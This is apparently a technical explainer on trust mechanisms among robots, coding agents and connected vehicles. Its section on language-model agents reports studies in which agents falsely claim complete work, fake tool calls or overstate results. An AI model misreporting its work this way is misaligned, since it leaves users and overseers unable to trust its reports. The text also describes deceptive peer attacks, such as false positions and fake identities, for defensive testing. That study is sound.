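Akbari and colleagues start with a normal margin and widen it after misleading reports, whereas Parwana and colleagues start with a cautious rate and relax it after good behaviour. The difference matters most for strangers. If A starts with a normal margin, an honest stranger isn't delayed, but a dishonest one can get close with its first false report. A cautious start protects A from that first report, but an attacker can behave well until A relaxes the rate. If the rate has risen from 0.8 to 2.4, the attacker can approach three times as fast before A has to react.

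In the illustrative margin rule, the base rate sets a newcomer's starting margin, and so how far its behaviour can narrow or widen that margin. A base rate of 0.5 gives a margin of 0.20 m, which good behaviour can halve. Raising the base rate to 0.9 reduces the starting margin to 0.12 m, which can then widen far more than it can narrow.

Starting with wide safety margins around unknown peers, like keeping a private record of each peer, works better in a warehouse, where the same robots meet repeatedly, than in city traffic. Cars that never meet again would always keep wide margins unless a central authority supplied a starting score for each car.

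Wrongly narrowing the margin lets A come closer to B than it ever should, whereas wrongly increasing the rate lets A approach too fast but leaves the required distance unchanged. The second mistake is less dangerous as long as A can brake hard enough, which is a good reason to keep a fixed minimum distance for all peers and adapt the rate to each one.

A has to change the margin inside a barrier function gradually. Suppose B is 0.15 m away and A's margin jumps from 0.10 to 0.20 m. Then h, the distance minus the margin, falls from 0.05 to −0.05 m, so A is outside the safe set and the guarantee no longer applies. If the margin widens at 0.05 m/s instead, A stays inside the set but has to start backing away. At a rate of 0.8 per second, h may shrink by at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 m/s, so the distance between the robots must grow by at least 0.01 m/s.

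### What excess caution costs

Too large a safety margin can stop a robot completely. Suppose a stream of robots crosses A's path at 1 m/s, with their centres 1 m apart and gaps of 0.8 m between them. A is 0.20 m wide, moves at 1 m/s and needs 0.4 s to cross a lane 0.20 m wide. The stream moves 0.4 m in that time, so A needs a gap of 0.6 m plus a margin on each side. With a margin of 0.10 m, A just fits. With the 0.20 m that the illustrative rule gives to strangers, A needs a gap of 1.0 m and has to wait until the stream thins out, even if every robot in it is honest.

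Two robots that distrust each other may each wait for the other to go first. As long as neither moves, they learn little about each other. They need a rule to break the deadlock, such as letting the one that arrived first cross slowly.

Infeasible constraints are harder to deal with because the controller has no answer at all. Stopping is often the best emergency response, but it doesn't help A if B and C are closing in from both sides. Garg and colleagues describe a different approach, which combines all the barrier functions into one:

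H = 1 − sum of e^(−k × h) over all constraints

If H is positive, so is every h, so the controller has to satisfy only one constraint. But that constraint gets stricter as the number of peers grows. With k = 2 and two peers each 0.5 m beyond the minimum distance, H is 0.26. A third peer at the same distance lowers H to −0.10, which classifies A as unsafe even though it is far enough from all three. Garg and colleagues therefore adjust the weights k while the robot moves. In their simulation, three robots drove safely along a narrow corridor and through a crossing used by six agents that didn't react to them. The supporting theorem again assumes unlimited control.

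A wider margin can also push A towards other robots, as in the laboratory test where two pairs of cars, none of them distrusted, ended up closer together. Separate constraints for each pair prevent A from moving too close to C while it avoids B. But A's movement towards C still reduces the distance between them, which lowers C's safety score. A may then distrust C because of a manoeuvre that A itself chose.

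In *Safe and Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) combine trust with barrier functions that allow for uncertainty. Their scheme is designed to guarantee safety even when it wrongly distrusts an honest vehicle, and they tested it in the simulators SUMO and CARLA. The honest vehicle still loses time, however. To choose sensible limits, a designer has to count the delays and blocked routes that distrust causes as well as the collisions it prevents.

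## Checking the stated plans of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a model such as GPT or Claude chooses the next action, for example editing a file or running a command. Agents that share a task report in text. One might write "I'll fix the login bug and run the tests", and later "Done, all tests pass". The agent's trajectory is the sequence of steps it takes, which an action log records along with the output of each command.

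Robot A could measure B's position with a camera, whatever B reported. A software agent often has no such sensor. It can read B's log or repeat B's work, but both take time and use tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. If B can alter its log, the log is also weaker evidence than a camera image. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an incident in which at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts contained faked tool calls.

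### Deciding whether to rerun a test

Suppose A and B are now coding agents. B reports that it has fixed a bug and that all tests pass, and A has to decide whether to accept the change or rerun the tests first. The loop still has five steps.

1. **Check.** A confirms that B sent the message and that the files and tests it mentions exist. If B reports 240 passed tests in a project with 225, A can reject the report without running anything.
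2. **Compare.** A looks in the log for the test command, its output and the version of the code it tested, or reruns the tests.
3. **Record.** A adds a pass or a failure to B's score. The Beta model works as before, but A should keep separate counts for different kinds of claim.
4. **Cost.** When A plans work that builds on B's change, it adds the expected cost of redoing that work if the report is false.
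5. **Threshold.** Instead of a clearance margin, A adjusts how doubtful a report must be before it reruns the tests.

The comparison is difficult because a report can be false even if every test passed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classified 339 false or unsupported claims from cases where a user objected and the agent admitted the problem. Only 6% misreported the result of a check, while 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". A would have had to check the intended repository to find the error, because rerunning the tests would not have revealed it.

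### How often reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues also examined 435 work reports sampled from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support. Their detector's reported accuracy figures imply that about one in five claims was unfaithful.

The detector, a language model with instructions based on the common kinds of error, compared each report with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Given only a one-sentence request, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Reading the log therefore works well if the log is complete and genuine. The human annotators used the same logs, so the test doesn't show how well the detector works when an agent has tampered with them.

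Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review collections of files and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates may not apply to routine work.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. But agents that admitted gaps in their review missed 77%. A peer can report honestly and still do poor work, so an agent needs to judge a peer's honesty and competence separately.

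When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate to subagents, the agents read more files. But in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, the agents didn't disclose that they were incomplete.

### Measuring trust by what agents pay to check

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust with a cooperative game in which checking costs money. Four agents must find a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent knows the answer to one puzzle. For the other puzzles, it sees which agents endorse an answer but not the answer itself.

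In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates a random agent. Each survivor's score is the number of coins it has left.

The same language model controlled three of the agents. The fourth was a scripted partner that always held the fourth puzzle, so paying to see that puzzle meant checking the partner. The partner was either always right or wrong in certain games:

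- game 1 only
- games 1 and 2
- games 1 to 3
- games 4 and 5
- games 1 and 5

The agents carried a summary from one game to the next in five runs with the reliable partner and ten 11-game runs for each pattern of failures. For comparison, Chen also ran each model without this memory in at least 50 separate games. The table shows the average number of checks per game, apparently for all three agents together, counting only games in which the partner was right.

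| Model | No memory | Reliable partner | Partner wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the first four models checked 58% to 85% less than they did without memory. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checks by 41%, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this change is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of checking hardly changed.

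To see how failures affect established trust, Chen made the partner fail in games 4 and 5, after three correct games. Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game with this partner, compared with 1.33 with a partner that never failed. Sonnet averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. These averages include the three games before the first failure, so they probably understate how much the failures increased checking.

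The models checked less again as the partner kept giving correct answers, but by the end of 11 games most still checked it more than they checked a reliable partner. Chen reports that failures close together caused more lasting suspicion than failures far apart. After failures in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner, compared with 24% after failures in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%.

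These models made almost the same total number of checks in both cases, so the grouping of failures changed where they checked but not how much. The comparison also exaggerates the difference, because a third of the games averaged for the spread-out failures came before the second failure.

Some models directed a smaller share of their checks at a partner that failed after a good start than at one that failed from the start, while others directed a larger share. In games 9 to 11, Opus directed 39% of its checks at a partner that had failed in games 4 and 5, and 55% at one that had failed in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 checked the partner with the later failures more (92%, against 82% for the one with the earlier failures), as did Gemini Pro (43% against 21%).

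### Trust or thrift

Agents might check less because they learn that checks cost coins and rarely change anything. The version without memory can't rule this out, because it removes both the partner's record and any lessons about how to play. Chen argues that agents who were only saving coins would check less whatever the partner's history. This argument works well for GPT-5.1, which checked almost three times as much after one early failure as with a reliable partner. It fails for Sonnet, which checked about equally in the two cases (2.19 and 2.20 checks).

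Multiplying each model's total by the share of checks aimed at the partner gives the approximate number of checks on the partner per game.

| Model | No memory | Reliable partner | Partner wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.18 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
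| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.58 | 1.38 | 1.12 |

GPT-5.1 made 2.38 fewer checks per game, but only 0.14 of that reduction was in checks on the partner. Nearly all the rest was in checks on copies of itself. Those copies may have earned its trust too, but Chen never varied their reliability, so there is no comparison to test this. The order of play also matters, because without memory the models checked the first two puzzles in round one and reached the partner's puzzle only in later rounds. A team that learned to escape in the first round might therefore stop checking the partner, whether or not it trusted the partner.

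The response to failure is much better evidence that the models use a partner's record. After a failure, checks on the partner rose from 0.06 to 0.56 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.16 to 0.52 for Opus, which thrift can't explain. Sonnet ignored one early failure but reacted strongly to two in a row. Most of these models clearly use a partner's record, but the large initial reductions in checking probably combine trust with ordinary learning about the game. Replacing a proven partner with a stranger halfway through a run would help to separate these effects. Checks should rise after the change if the model trusted that particular partner, but stay low if it was only being thrifty.

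Chen also found that models that formed more trust tended to score better. With a reliable partner, though, the fewer checks a model made, the higher it scored, as expected when checks cost coins and the partner is always right. Gemini Flash did worst in every condition, and in runs with failures, 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. The game is designed to penalize hesitation. More checking might improve scores if one wrong password killed the whole team.

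A model may also check often without distrusting anyone. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios with stated costs and calculated the best choice at each step. In 32 scenarios the best first move was not to test either partner, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. GPT-5.6 Sol, which skipped that test, made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios. Chu and Huang conclude that how often a model checks is a poor measure of whether its trust is well judged.

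### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself if

cost of the check < chance the report is false × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided.

Suppose rerunning B's tests takes A 2 minutes and reveals 90% of false reports. Each false report that A misses adds 20 minutes of work later. The expected saving from a rerun is then 18 minutes times the chance that the report is false, so a rerun is worthwhile when that chance is above 11%.

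| B's record | Chance the report is false | Expected saving | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks yet | 50% | 9.0 min | Rerun |
| 4 passes | 17% | 3.0 min | Rerun |
| 8 passes | 10% | 1.8 min | Accept |
| 8 passes, 1 failure | 18% | 3.3 min | Rerun |

If a missed error wastes 200 minutes instead of 20, B needs 89 passes in a row before A should accept a report without checking. But 50% is a pessimistic starting point. If A starts from the one in five implied by Yang and colleagues' data, two passes are enough in the 20-minute case.

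A may also be able to check more quickly by reading the log. Suppose this takes 0.2 minutes and catches 60% of false reports. If 20% of reports are false, reading the log saves 2.4 minutes on average, and a rerun saves 3.6. The rerun saves 1.2 minutes more but takes 1.8 minutes longer, so A should read the log. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the same rule for chains of agents, but also accounts for the chance that A's own step succeeds. If A's step fails half the time, catching B's errors is worth half as much.

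*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) includes a proof that a check uses resources without any benefit if the agent would make the same decision whatever the result. For example, if A will run the full test suite before release anyway and nothing depends on the result until then, A gains nothing by rerunning B's tests now.

These calculations treat each report separately, but a check also helps A decide what to do with B's later reports. In 15 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more up front but revealed which partner was reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the immediate saving in all 15 and Sonnet 5 in 14, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If A stops checking altogether after B passes eight checks, A will not notice when B gets worse, so A should still check a few reports at random.

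### How often to check a continuing task

In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess (2026) considers how closely one agent should watch another over time. The paper uses promise theory, in which an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. The receiver of a promise decides whether to rely on it and bears the consequences, so the receiver must also decide how often to check.

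Burgess treats trust as a form of energy. The trust gap is the difference between the receiver's assessment of its own effort in accepting the promise and its assessment of what the sender will deliver. The receiver can respond to the gap by checking or by accepting some risk:

trust gap = ½ρv² + accepted risk

Here v is the rate of checking and ρ sets how much effort a given rate requires. Solving for v gives

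v = √(2 × (trust gap − accepted risk) / ρ).

With ρ = 2 and no accepted risk, the receiver needs to make 2 checks an hour for a gap of 4 and 4 checks an hour for a gap of 16. Accepting a risk of 12 lowers the rate for the gap of 16 to 2 checks an hour. If the gap is negative, the receiver doesn't need to check.

Burgess squares the rate of checking by analogy with kinetic energy, but gives no data to support this. Under the formula, doubling the rate quadruples the effort, whereas four reruns of a test normally take only twice as much effort as two. Burgess's formula also doesn't show how to turn a record of passes and failures into a trust gap.

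Ordinary costs can lead to a square root too. Suppose each check costs c, faults begin at a rate of f per hour, and a fault causes a loss of L per hour until A finds it. With v evenly spaced checks an hour, a fault lasts 1/(2v) hours on average. The total hourly cost is

c × v + f × L / (2v),

which is lowest when v = √(f × L / (2c)). If a check costs $1, a fault begins every 50 hours on average and an undiscovered fault costs $100 an hour, A should check once an hour. If faults become four times as frequent, it should check twice an hour. This assumes that faults are rare and last until a check finds them.

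### Agreement among agents as a guide to what to check

If A can check only some answers, choosing those on which its peers disagree can be a mistake when the peers share a weakness. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers voting on an answer. In one case, each worker is wrong 20% of the time in ordinary conditions, but a shared failure occurs 10% of the time and raises each worker's error rate to 90%.

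With those numbers, a unanimous vote is wrong 24% of the time and a 5–4 vote 21% of the time. If the verifier is almost always right, A should check the unanimous votes first. If the verifier shares the workers' weakness and always fails when they do, checking a unanimous vote makes the result slightly worse, and A should check the close votes instead. Agents that run on the same model may well share weaknesses, so it helps to have a verifier built on a different model.

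### Do agents weigh peers by their record?

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained small models to answer questions with the help of two peers. The models saw five earlier rounds in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong, but the peers swapped behaviour in the final round. A model that relied on the peers' records should have done much worse after the swap. One model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% when it could read the peers' reasoning, so it was mostly judging the current answers.

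The researchers then split the task in two, so that the model assessed the peers from their history alone before seeing the new question. Training that rewarded the same model for naming the reliable peer raised its accuracy from 86.5% to 100%. Leading models identified the reliable peer more than 85% of the time without extra training. But because the two-stage method relies on the peers' history, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash dropped by more than 40% when the peers swapped behaviour.

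Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, found that peers typically talked models out of more correct answers than wrong ones. In their test, a peer earned trust by having agreed with the model in the past, whether or not the peer had been right. Agents that rate peers by past agreement will favour those that share their mistakes.

Choosing better peers doesn't always produce better answers. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents one passage of text, but only two of the passages helped answer the question. A separate algorithm chose whom each agent consulted, with or without a memory of which peers had helped before. With memory, the rate of consulting other agents with useful passages rose by 4 to 5 percentage points in two models. Answer scores changed by −1.3 points in one model (95% interval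 −3.2 to +0.6) and +0.2 in the other (−0.6 to +1.0).

There was little room for improvement, because even without saved memory the algorithm beat random choice by only about 3 points in the first model and 1 in the second. The tests by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, always included one strong peer for the agent to find. A record is most useful when peers differ greatly and the agent can use what the best one provides.

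Other systems give agents more detailed records. *Σ-Mem* (2026) keeps a separate record for each peer and type of task, and notes which peers tend to fail together. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) combines an agent's own experience with reports from witnesses. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents exchange written gossip instead of scores, which lets them explain why a peer behaved badly.

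### Reputation in agent protocols

Two common standards for connecting agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, define how agents communicate with tools and with each other but leave trust to the application. ERC-8004, a proposed standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, is designed to fill this gap with three public registries. One lists agents' identities, one stores clients' ratings of them, and one is meant to hold independent checks of their work.

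In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to May 2026 and looked for signs that one party controlled many reviewer accounts.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
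| Rated agents with no valid ratings after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry stops agents from rating themselves, but an owner can easily open another account. Ratings rarely come with evidence that the reviewer used the service, and reviewers use the scale to measure different things. The registry for independent checks, which could have supplied better evidence, was not yet in use on any of the three blockchains.

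*AgentValve* (2026) points out that one top rating is enough to lift the typical rated agent above a threshold of 90, and that the registry does not limit how much a buyer may then lose. An agent that uses such ratings should give strangers' testimony almost no weight and limit the value of the first job. It can then raise the limit as the work passes the agent's own checks.

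## Testing a trust mechanism against misleading agents

A good test includes dishonest peers that behave well until the agent relaxes its limits. It must also measure how the mechanism treats honest peers, because an agent could catch every attacker by distrusting every peer.

### Which peers to include

A test needs four kinds of peer:

- honest peers with ordinary measurement errors
- faulty peers, such as a robot with a badly calibrated sensor
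- honest peers that change their plans and announce the change
- peers that mislead on purpose

Honest changes of plan are easy to overlook, and they can make a good detector unreliable. Kalogiannis, Khodaei and colleagues (2022), in *Attack Impact and Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Platoons*, simulated a detector that used a Kalman filter to check whether cars in a platoon were moving normally. It could detect attacks while the platoon kept its formation, but it raised a false alarm when an honest car joined in the middle of the platoon or left it. The car behind has to drop back to make room, and the detector treated the larger gap as misbehaviour.

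A test should use the strongest attackers that the system's rules allow. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* tests a merge in which two platoons of ten honest vehicles have to agree on a speed between 0 and 40 while ten attackers try to stop them. The worst possible attack is for all ten to keep sending the same extreme value, 0 or 40. The honest vehicles also have as few communication links as the method permits, so losing any one link would split the group. A mechanism that works under these conditions should also work against weaker attackers in a better-connected group.

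One run isn't enough to test a trust mechanism, because the number of attackers and where they drive vary by chance. The simulation in *IPEK* makes each vehicle an attacker with a fixed probability. With 150 vehicles and a probability of 25%, the number of attackers ranged from 30 to 44 over ten runs.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| False alarms | The share of honest reports that set off an alarm |
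| Detection delay | The time from the first false report to the receiver's response |
| Minimum distance | The smallest gap between any two agents, including those that nobody doubts |
| Time lost to caution | The extra travel time when every peer is honest |
| Recovery | The time until a wrongly accused peer gets its normal treatment back |

Researchers need to say which event they measure the detection delay from. Robot B sends its false forecast at the start and first fails a check at second 3, so the delay is three seconds when measured from the forecast, but less than two when measured from the moment B visibly leaves its reported path.

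A test needs to count crashes as well as detections. Kalogiannis and colleagues warn that sophisticated attacks can still cause crashes after the platoon has detected them and increased its gaps. The test also needs to measure the gaps between vehicles. When a dishonest leader reported too low a speed at 100 km/h, the gaps in one type of platoon grew from 35 to 230 m, which defeats the purpose of driving in a platoon.

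Most studies of detectors report precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of false reports that set off an alarm. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are false, and a detector flags 45 of them along with 95 honest ones. Its recall is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, but only 45 of its 140 alarms are correct, so its precision is 32% and its F1 score is 0.47. Its accuracy, the share of all reports it classifies correctly, is 90%, while a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 95%. For this reason, *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) recommends precision and recall when false messages are much rarer or much more common than honest ones.

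They also recommend checking how evenly the errors are spread over the receiving vehicles, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. Suppose four cars miss an average of 10% of false messages. The coefficient is 0 if each car misses 10%, but 0.75 if three miss none and the fourth misses 40%. The fourth car may be in a place where the detector doesn't work, which you couldn't tell from the average.

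### What to compare with

Three simple alternatives show whether a trust mechanism is worth having.

**Believe everyone.** The agent accepts every authentic report. This shows how much harm the attackers can do.

In the **believe-no-one** baseline, the agent relies only on its own sensors and predictions. If it does as well as an agent using the trust mechanism, the reports weren't useful. The merging experiment by Chahine and colleagues included both this baseline and the previous one.

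A fixed-margin baseline keeps the agent the same distance from every peer. The margin should be wide enough that the agent loses as much time as it does with the trust mechanism. If the trust mechanism then achieves a larger minimum distance, it is adding space where it is needed. Comparing the mechanism only with a narrow margin would show little more than that wider margins keep robots further apart.

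### Five deceptive patterns

Each pattern defeats a different step in the loop of check, compare, record, cost and threshold. If the record is wrong, the trust cost and threshold will be too.

| Pattern | Step it defeats | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour, then betrayal | Record | Sudden failures after a long good record | Forgetting old results, and a rule that overrides the score after one dangerous discrepancy |
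| Small errors within the tolerance | Compare | Errors that keep pointing the same way | Adding up errors over time, and a margin larger than the tolerance |
| A consistent false story | Check | Messages that agree with each other but not with a camera | Observations the sender can't influence |
| False testimony | Record | Ratings that contradict the receiver's own experience | Discounting witnesses by their records, and limits on voting |
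| Many identities | Check and record | Agents that nobody can see | Control over certificates, and neighbours that confirm positions |

### Good behaviour followed by betrayal

Suppose B passes 20 checks and then fails three. The table compares A's Beta score for B with and without a forgetting factor of 0.9.

| | No forgetting | Forgetting factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score after 20 passes | 0.95 | 0.91 |
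| After one failure | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| After two failures | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| After three failures | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Failures in a row needed to fall below 0.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Passes in a row needed to return to 0.9 after three failures | 15 | 26 |

Without forgetting, B's score after three failures is still about the same as that of a peer that has passed four checks and failed none. Forgetting lowers B's score to that of a peer that has passed a single check.

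The last row shows the disadvantage of forgetting. If A caused the three failures itself, for instance because its camera was dirty, an honest B needs 26 passes to get back to 0.9 with forgetting, but only 15 without it. A test that includes betrayal but no wrong accusations would therefore make forgetting look better than it is.

Forgetting also can't help before the first failure, which may be the one that causes the crash. The attackers in *IPEK* behave honestly until a certain condition is met, and then report that a real hazard on the road isn't there. A test should include betrayals at dangerous moments, such as when the robots' paths cross, and measure the distance between the robots as well as the score. If A requires more checks or a wider margin in such situations, even a peer with an excellent record can do less damage.

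### Small errors within the tolerance

A's 95% limit corresponds to a discrepancy of 0.196 m. B can therefore stay 0.19 m ahead of every position it reports without failing a check, which is almost twice A's normal margin of 0.10 m. If A plans its path from B's reports, the robots could collide even though B has passed every check.

*Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) shows how much harm errors can do when a trust mechanism tolerates them. It simulated drivers in Sioux Falls who chose routes each day based on their own experience and a navigation service's advice. For 50 days, the service understated travel times on routes through ten central road links. The drivers' trust in the service was a Beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.95, and inaccurate advice counted five times as much as accurate advice. Advice counted as inaccurate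 only if its average error was above six minutes.

| Understatement | Extra travel time, constant trust | Extra travel time, changing trust |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 65.3% | 5.6% |

Ka and Ukkusuri emphasise that adjusting trust prevented about 91% of the harm when agents understated trip times by 70%. But when they understated them by 30%, the errors stayed within the mechanism's tolerance, so trust didn't fall and almost no harm was prevented. The 30% understatement therefore did more harm than claiming that the trip would take no time. Adjusting trust still made little difference at 40%, where the harm must have been even greater, so an attacker who knew the tolerance would choose an error just below it. A test should search for the most harmful error that the mechanism tolerates, instead of trying only large ones.

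The study also shows why such a test needs a "believe no one" baseline. In the model, honest advice only repeats the travel times that drivers learn from their own experience, so they lose nothing by ignoring it. The attack would not have added any travel time for drivers who never used the service. This also explains why traffic returned to normal at once after the strongest attack, although trust took about 77 days longer to recover. A real navigation service also has information about roads that a driver hasn't used that day, so lasting distrust would make drivers miss useful advice.

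The researchers measured how the penalty for inaccurate advice affects recovery. At an understatement of 70%, they raised the weight of inaccurate advice from equal to that of accurate advice to 15 times as much. The extra travel time fell from 7.8% to 1.2%, but trust took 88 days to recover instead of 38.

### A consistent false story

The simplest way for an agent to lie consistently is to add a constant error to its position. One type of attacker in VeReMi adds the same offset, about 290 m, to every position it reports. The reported positions change exactly as the car moves, so comparing one message with the next doesn't expose the error. Van der Heijden and colleagues tested a check that flags cars that hardly move. In dense traffic with 30% attackers, its precision against this attack was also 30%, no better than flagging messages at random. Flagging positions beyond a set radio range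 worked for some receivers, depending on where they were relative to the attacker.

False reports can also be made to fit the surrounding traffic. In *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm*, Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called SixPack v2, in which a car falsely reports emergency braking and then gradually brings its reported movement back into line with its real one. They simulated 536 vehicles in Luxembourg, 27 of them attackers. The comparison system, F2MD, checked whether messages were plausible and combined the reports of several vehicles. Its precision was slightly above 0.4 when 10% of the vehicles took part but fell to about 0.23 when all did, because they all applied the same kind of check to the same believable messages and their false alarms added up.

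The researchers then used cameras at traffic lights. The system raised an alarm if a car reported a position within 100 m of a camera and the camera detected no vehicle within 2 m of that position. It raised no false alarms in any test, and its median F1 score reached 0.94 with cameras at all 43 sets of traffic lights.

These results strongly support the use of independent observations, but the figures would probably be worse on real streets. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues note that satellite positions can be up to 5 m off among tall buildings, so a 2 m tolerance would flag some honest cars there. An attacker could also report a position next to another real car, since the system only checks that some vehicle is there.

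The F1 score is also hard to interpret. With perfect precision, a score of 0.94 implies a recall of 0.89, but 43 cameras with a range of 100 m would cover perhaps a quarter of the area's 84 km of road. Either most of the attacks happened near traffic lights, or the recall figure excludes many false messages that no camera could check.

### False testimony and many identities

The attackers in *IPEK* also send false ratings, giving 0 to honest vehicles and 1 to each other. *SAFE* (2026), a method for collecting such ratings, limits the damage by giving more weight to witnesses with better records. It also keeps only the latest rating from each witness about each vehicle and event, so repeating a false rating has no further effect.

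*SAFE* still requires honest witnesses to outnumber colluding ones at each event, which is a stronger condition than an honest majority on the road. If a quarter of all vehicles lie, liars are in the majority 25% of the time with one random witness, 16% with three, and 10% with five. Colluding vehicles may also travel together, which makes a dishonest majority more likely. A test should therefore vary the share of liars among the witnesses, not only the share in the whole fleet.

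One attacker can create such a majority by pretending to be many vehicles, which is called a Sybil attack. Ka and Ukkusuri cite a study in which fake users made up 3% of a navigation service's users and increased average travel time by about 20%.

*Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control* (2017) deals with false identities used to influence traffic lights. Its method looks for impossible overtaking and unusual reactions to signals, and asks neighbouring vehicles to confirm positions. For example, if a real car drives through the place where another car is reported to be, the second car probably doesn't exist. In the simulations, protecting the traffic lights required combining several checks.

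Certificates make false identities harder to create but don't rule them out. As Kalogiannis and colleagues describe, each vehicle receives several anonymous certificates and switches between them to protect its privacy. If more than one is valid at the same time, a single vehicle can appear as several. When a vehicle switches certificates, other vehicles also can't link it to the record they kept on it, unless an authority connects the old identity to the new one. A simulation that gives every vehicle one permanent name avoids both problems, so it may make a vehicle's private record of its peers look more useful than it would be on the road.

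### Recorded messages and vehicles that react

The VeReMi dataset makes detectors easy to compare because anyone can run a new detector on the same recorded messages. Van der Heijden and colleagues ran 225 simulations of 100 seconds each, with five types of attacker, three shares of attackers and three levels of traffic. They saved every message that each vehicle received, together with the ground truth.

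But the cars in a recording can't react to a detector. If it raises an alarm at second 20, no car brakes or keeps a wider margin, so the recording can't show whether the alarm came early enough or whether the reaction would have caused another problem. Van der Heijden and colleagues state that VeReMi is for testing detection, not response, and that it can't directly evaluate trust over time. It can test the loop's check and compare steps, but not the trust cost or the threshold.

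The high share of attackers also makes precision look better than it would be in ordinary traffic. According to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024), a larger version of VeReMi has 19 types of attack, and 30% of the vehicles misbehave in each. The detector in the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, has a precision of 32% when 5% of messages are false and 79% when 30% are false.

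*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for closed-loop tests, in which vehicles react to messages while the simulation is running. The framework includes 76 types of attack in nine groups.

1. The simulated vehicles create messages from their true positions and speeds, and the attackers change theirs.
2. A simulated radio network delivers the messages.
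3. Safety applications in the receiving vehicles may request a new speed, for example to avoid a collision at a junction.
4. The vehicles move accordingly, and their new positions and speeds go into the next messages.

Gaber and colleagues simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. Of these, 374 were attackers, and 150 of the others reacted to messages. The table counts a collision as linked to a false message if a vehicle involved was acting on such a message at the time.

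| Attacks | Collisions | Linked to a false message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| Speed | 105 | 17 |
| False identities | 76 | 7 |
| Heading | 75 | 0 |
| Position | 74 | 1 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 66 | 0 |
| Flooding with messages | 65 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 62 | 3 |
| Replayed or outdated data | 61 | 0 |
| Attacks on particular safety applications | 60 | 1 |
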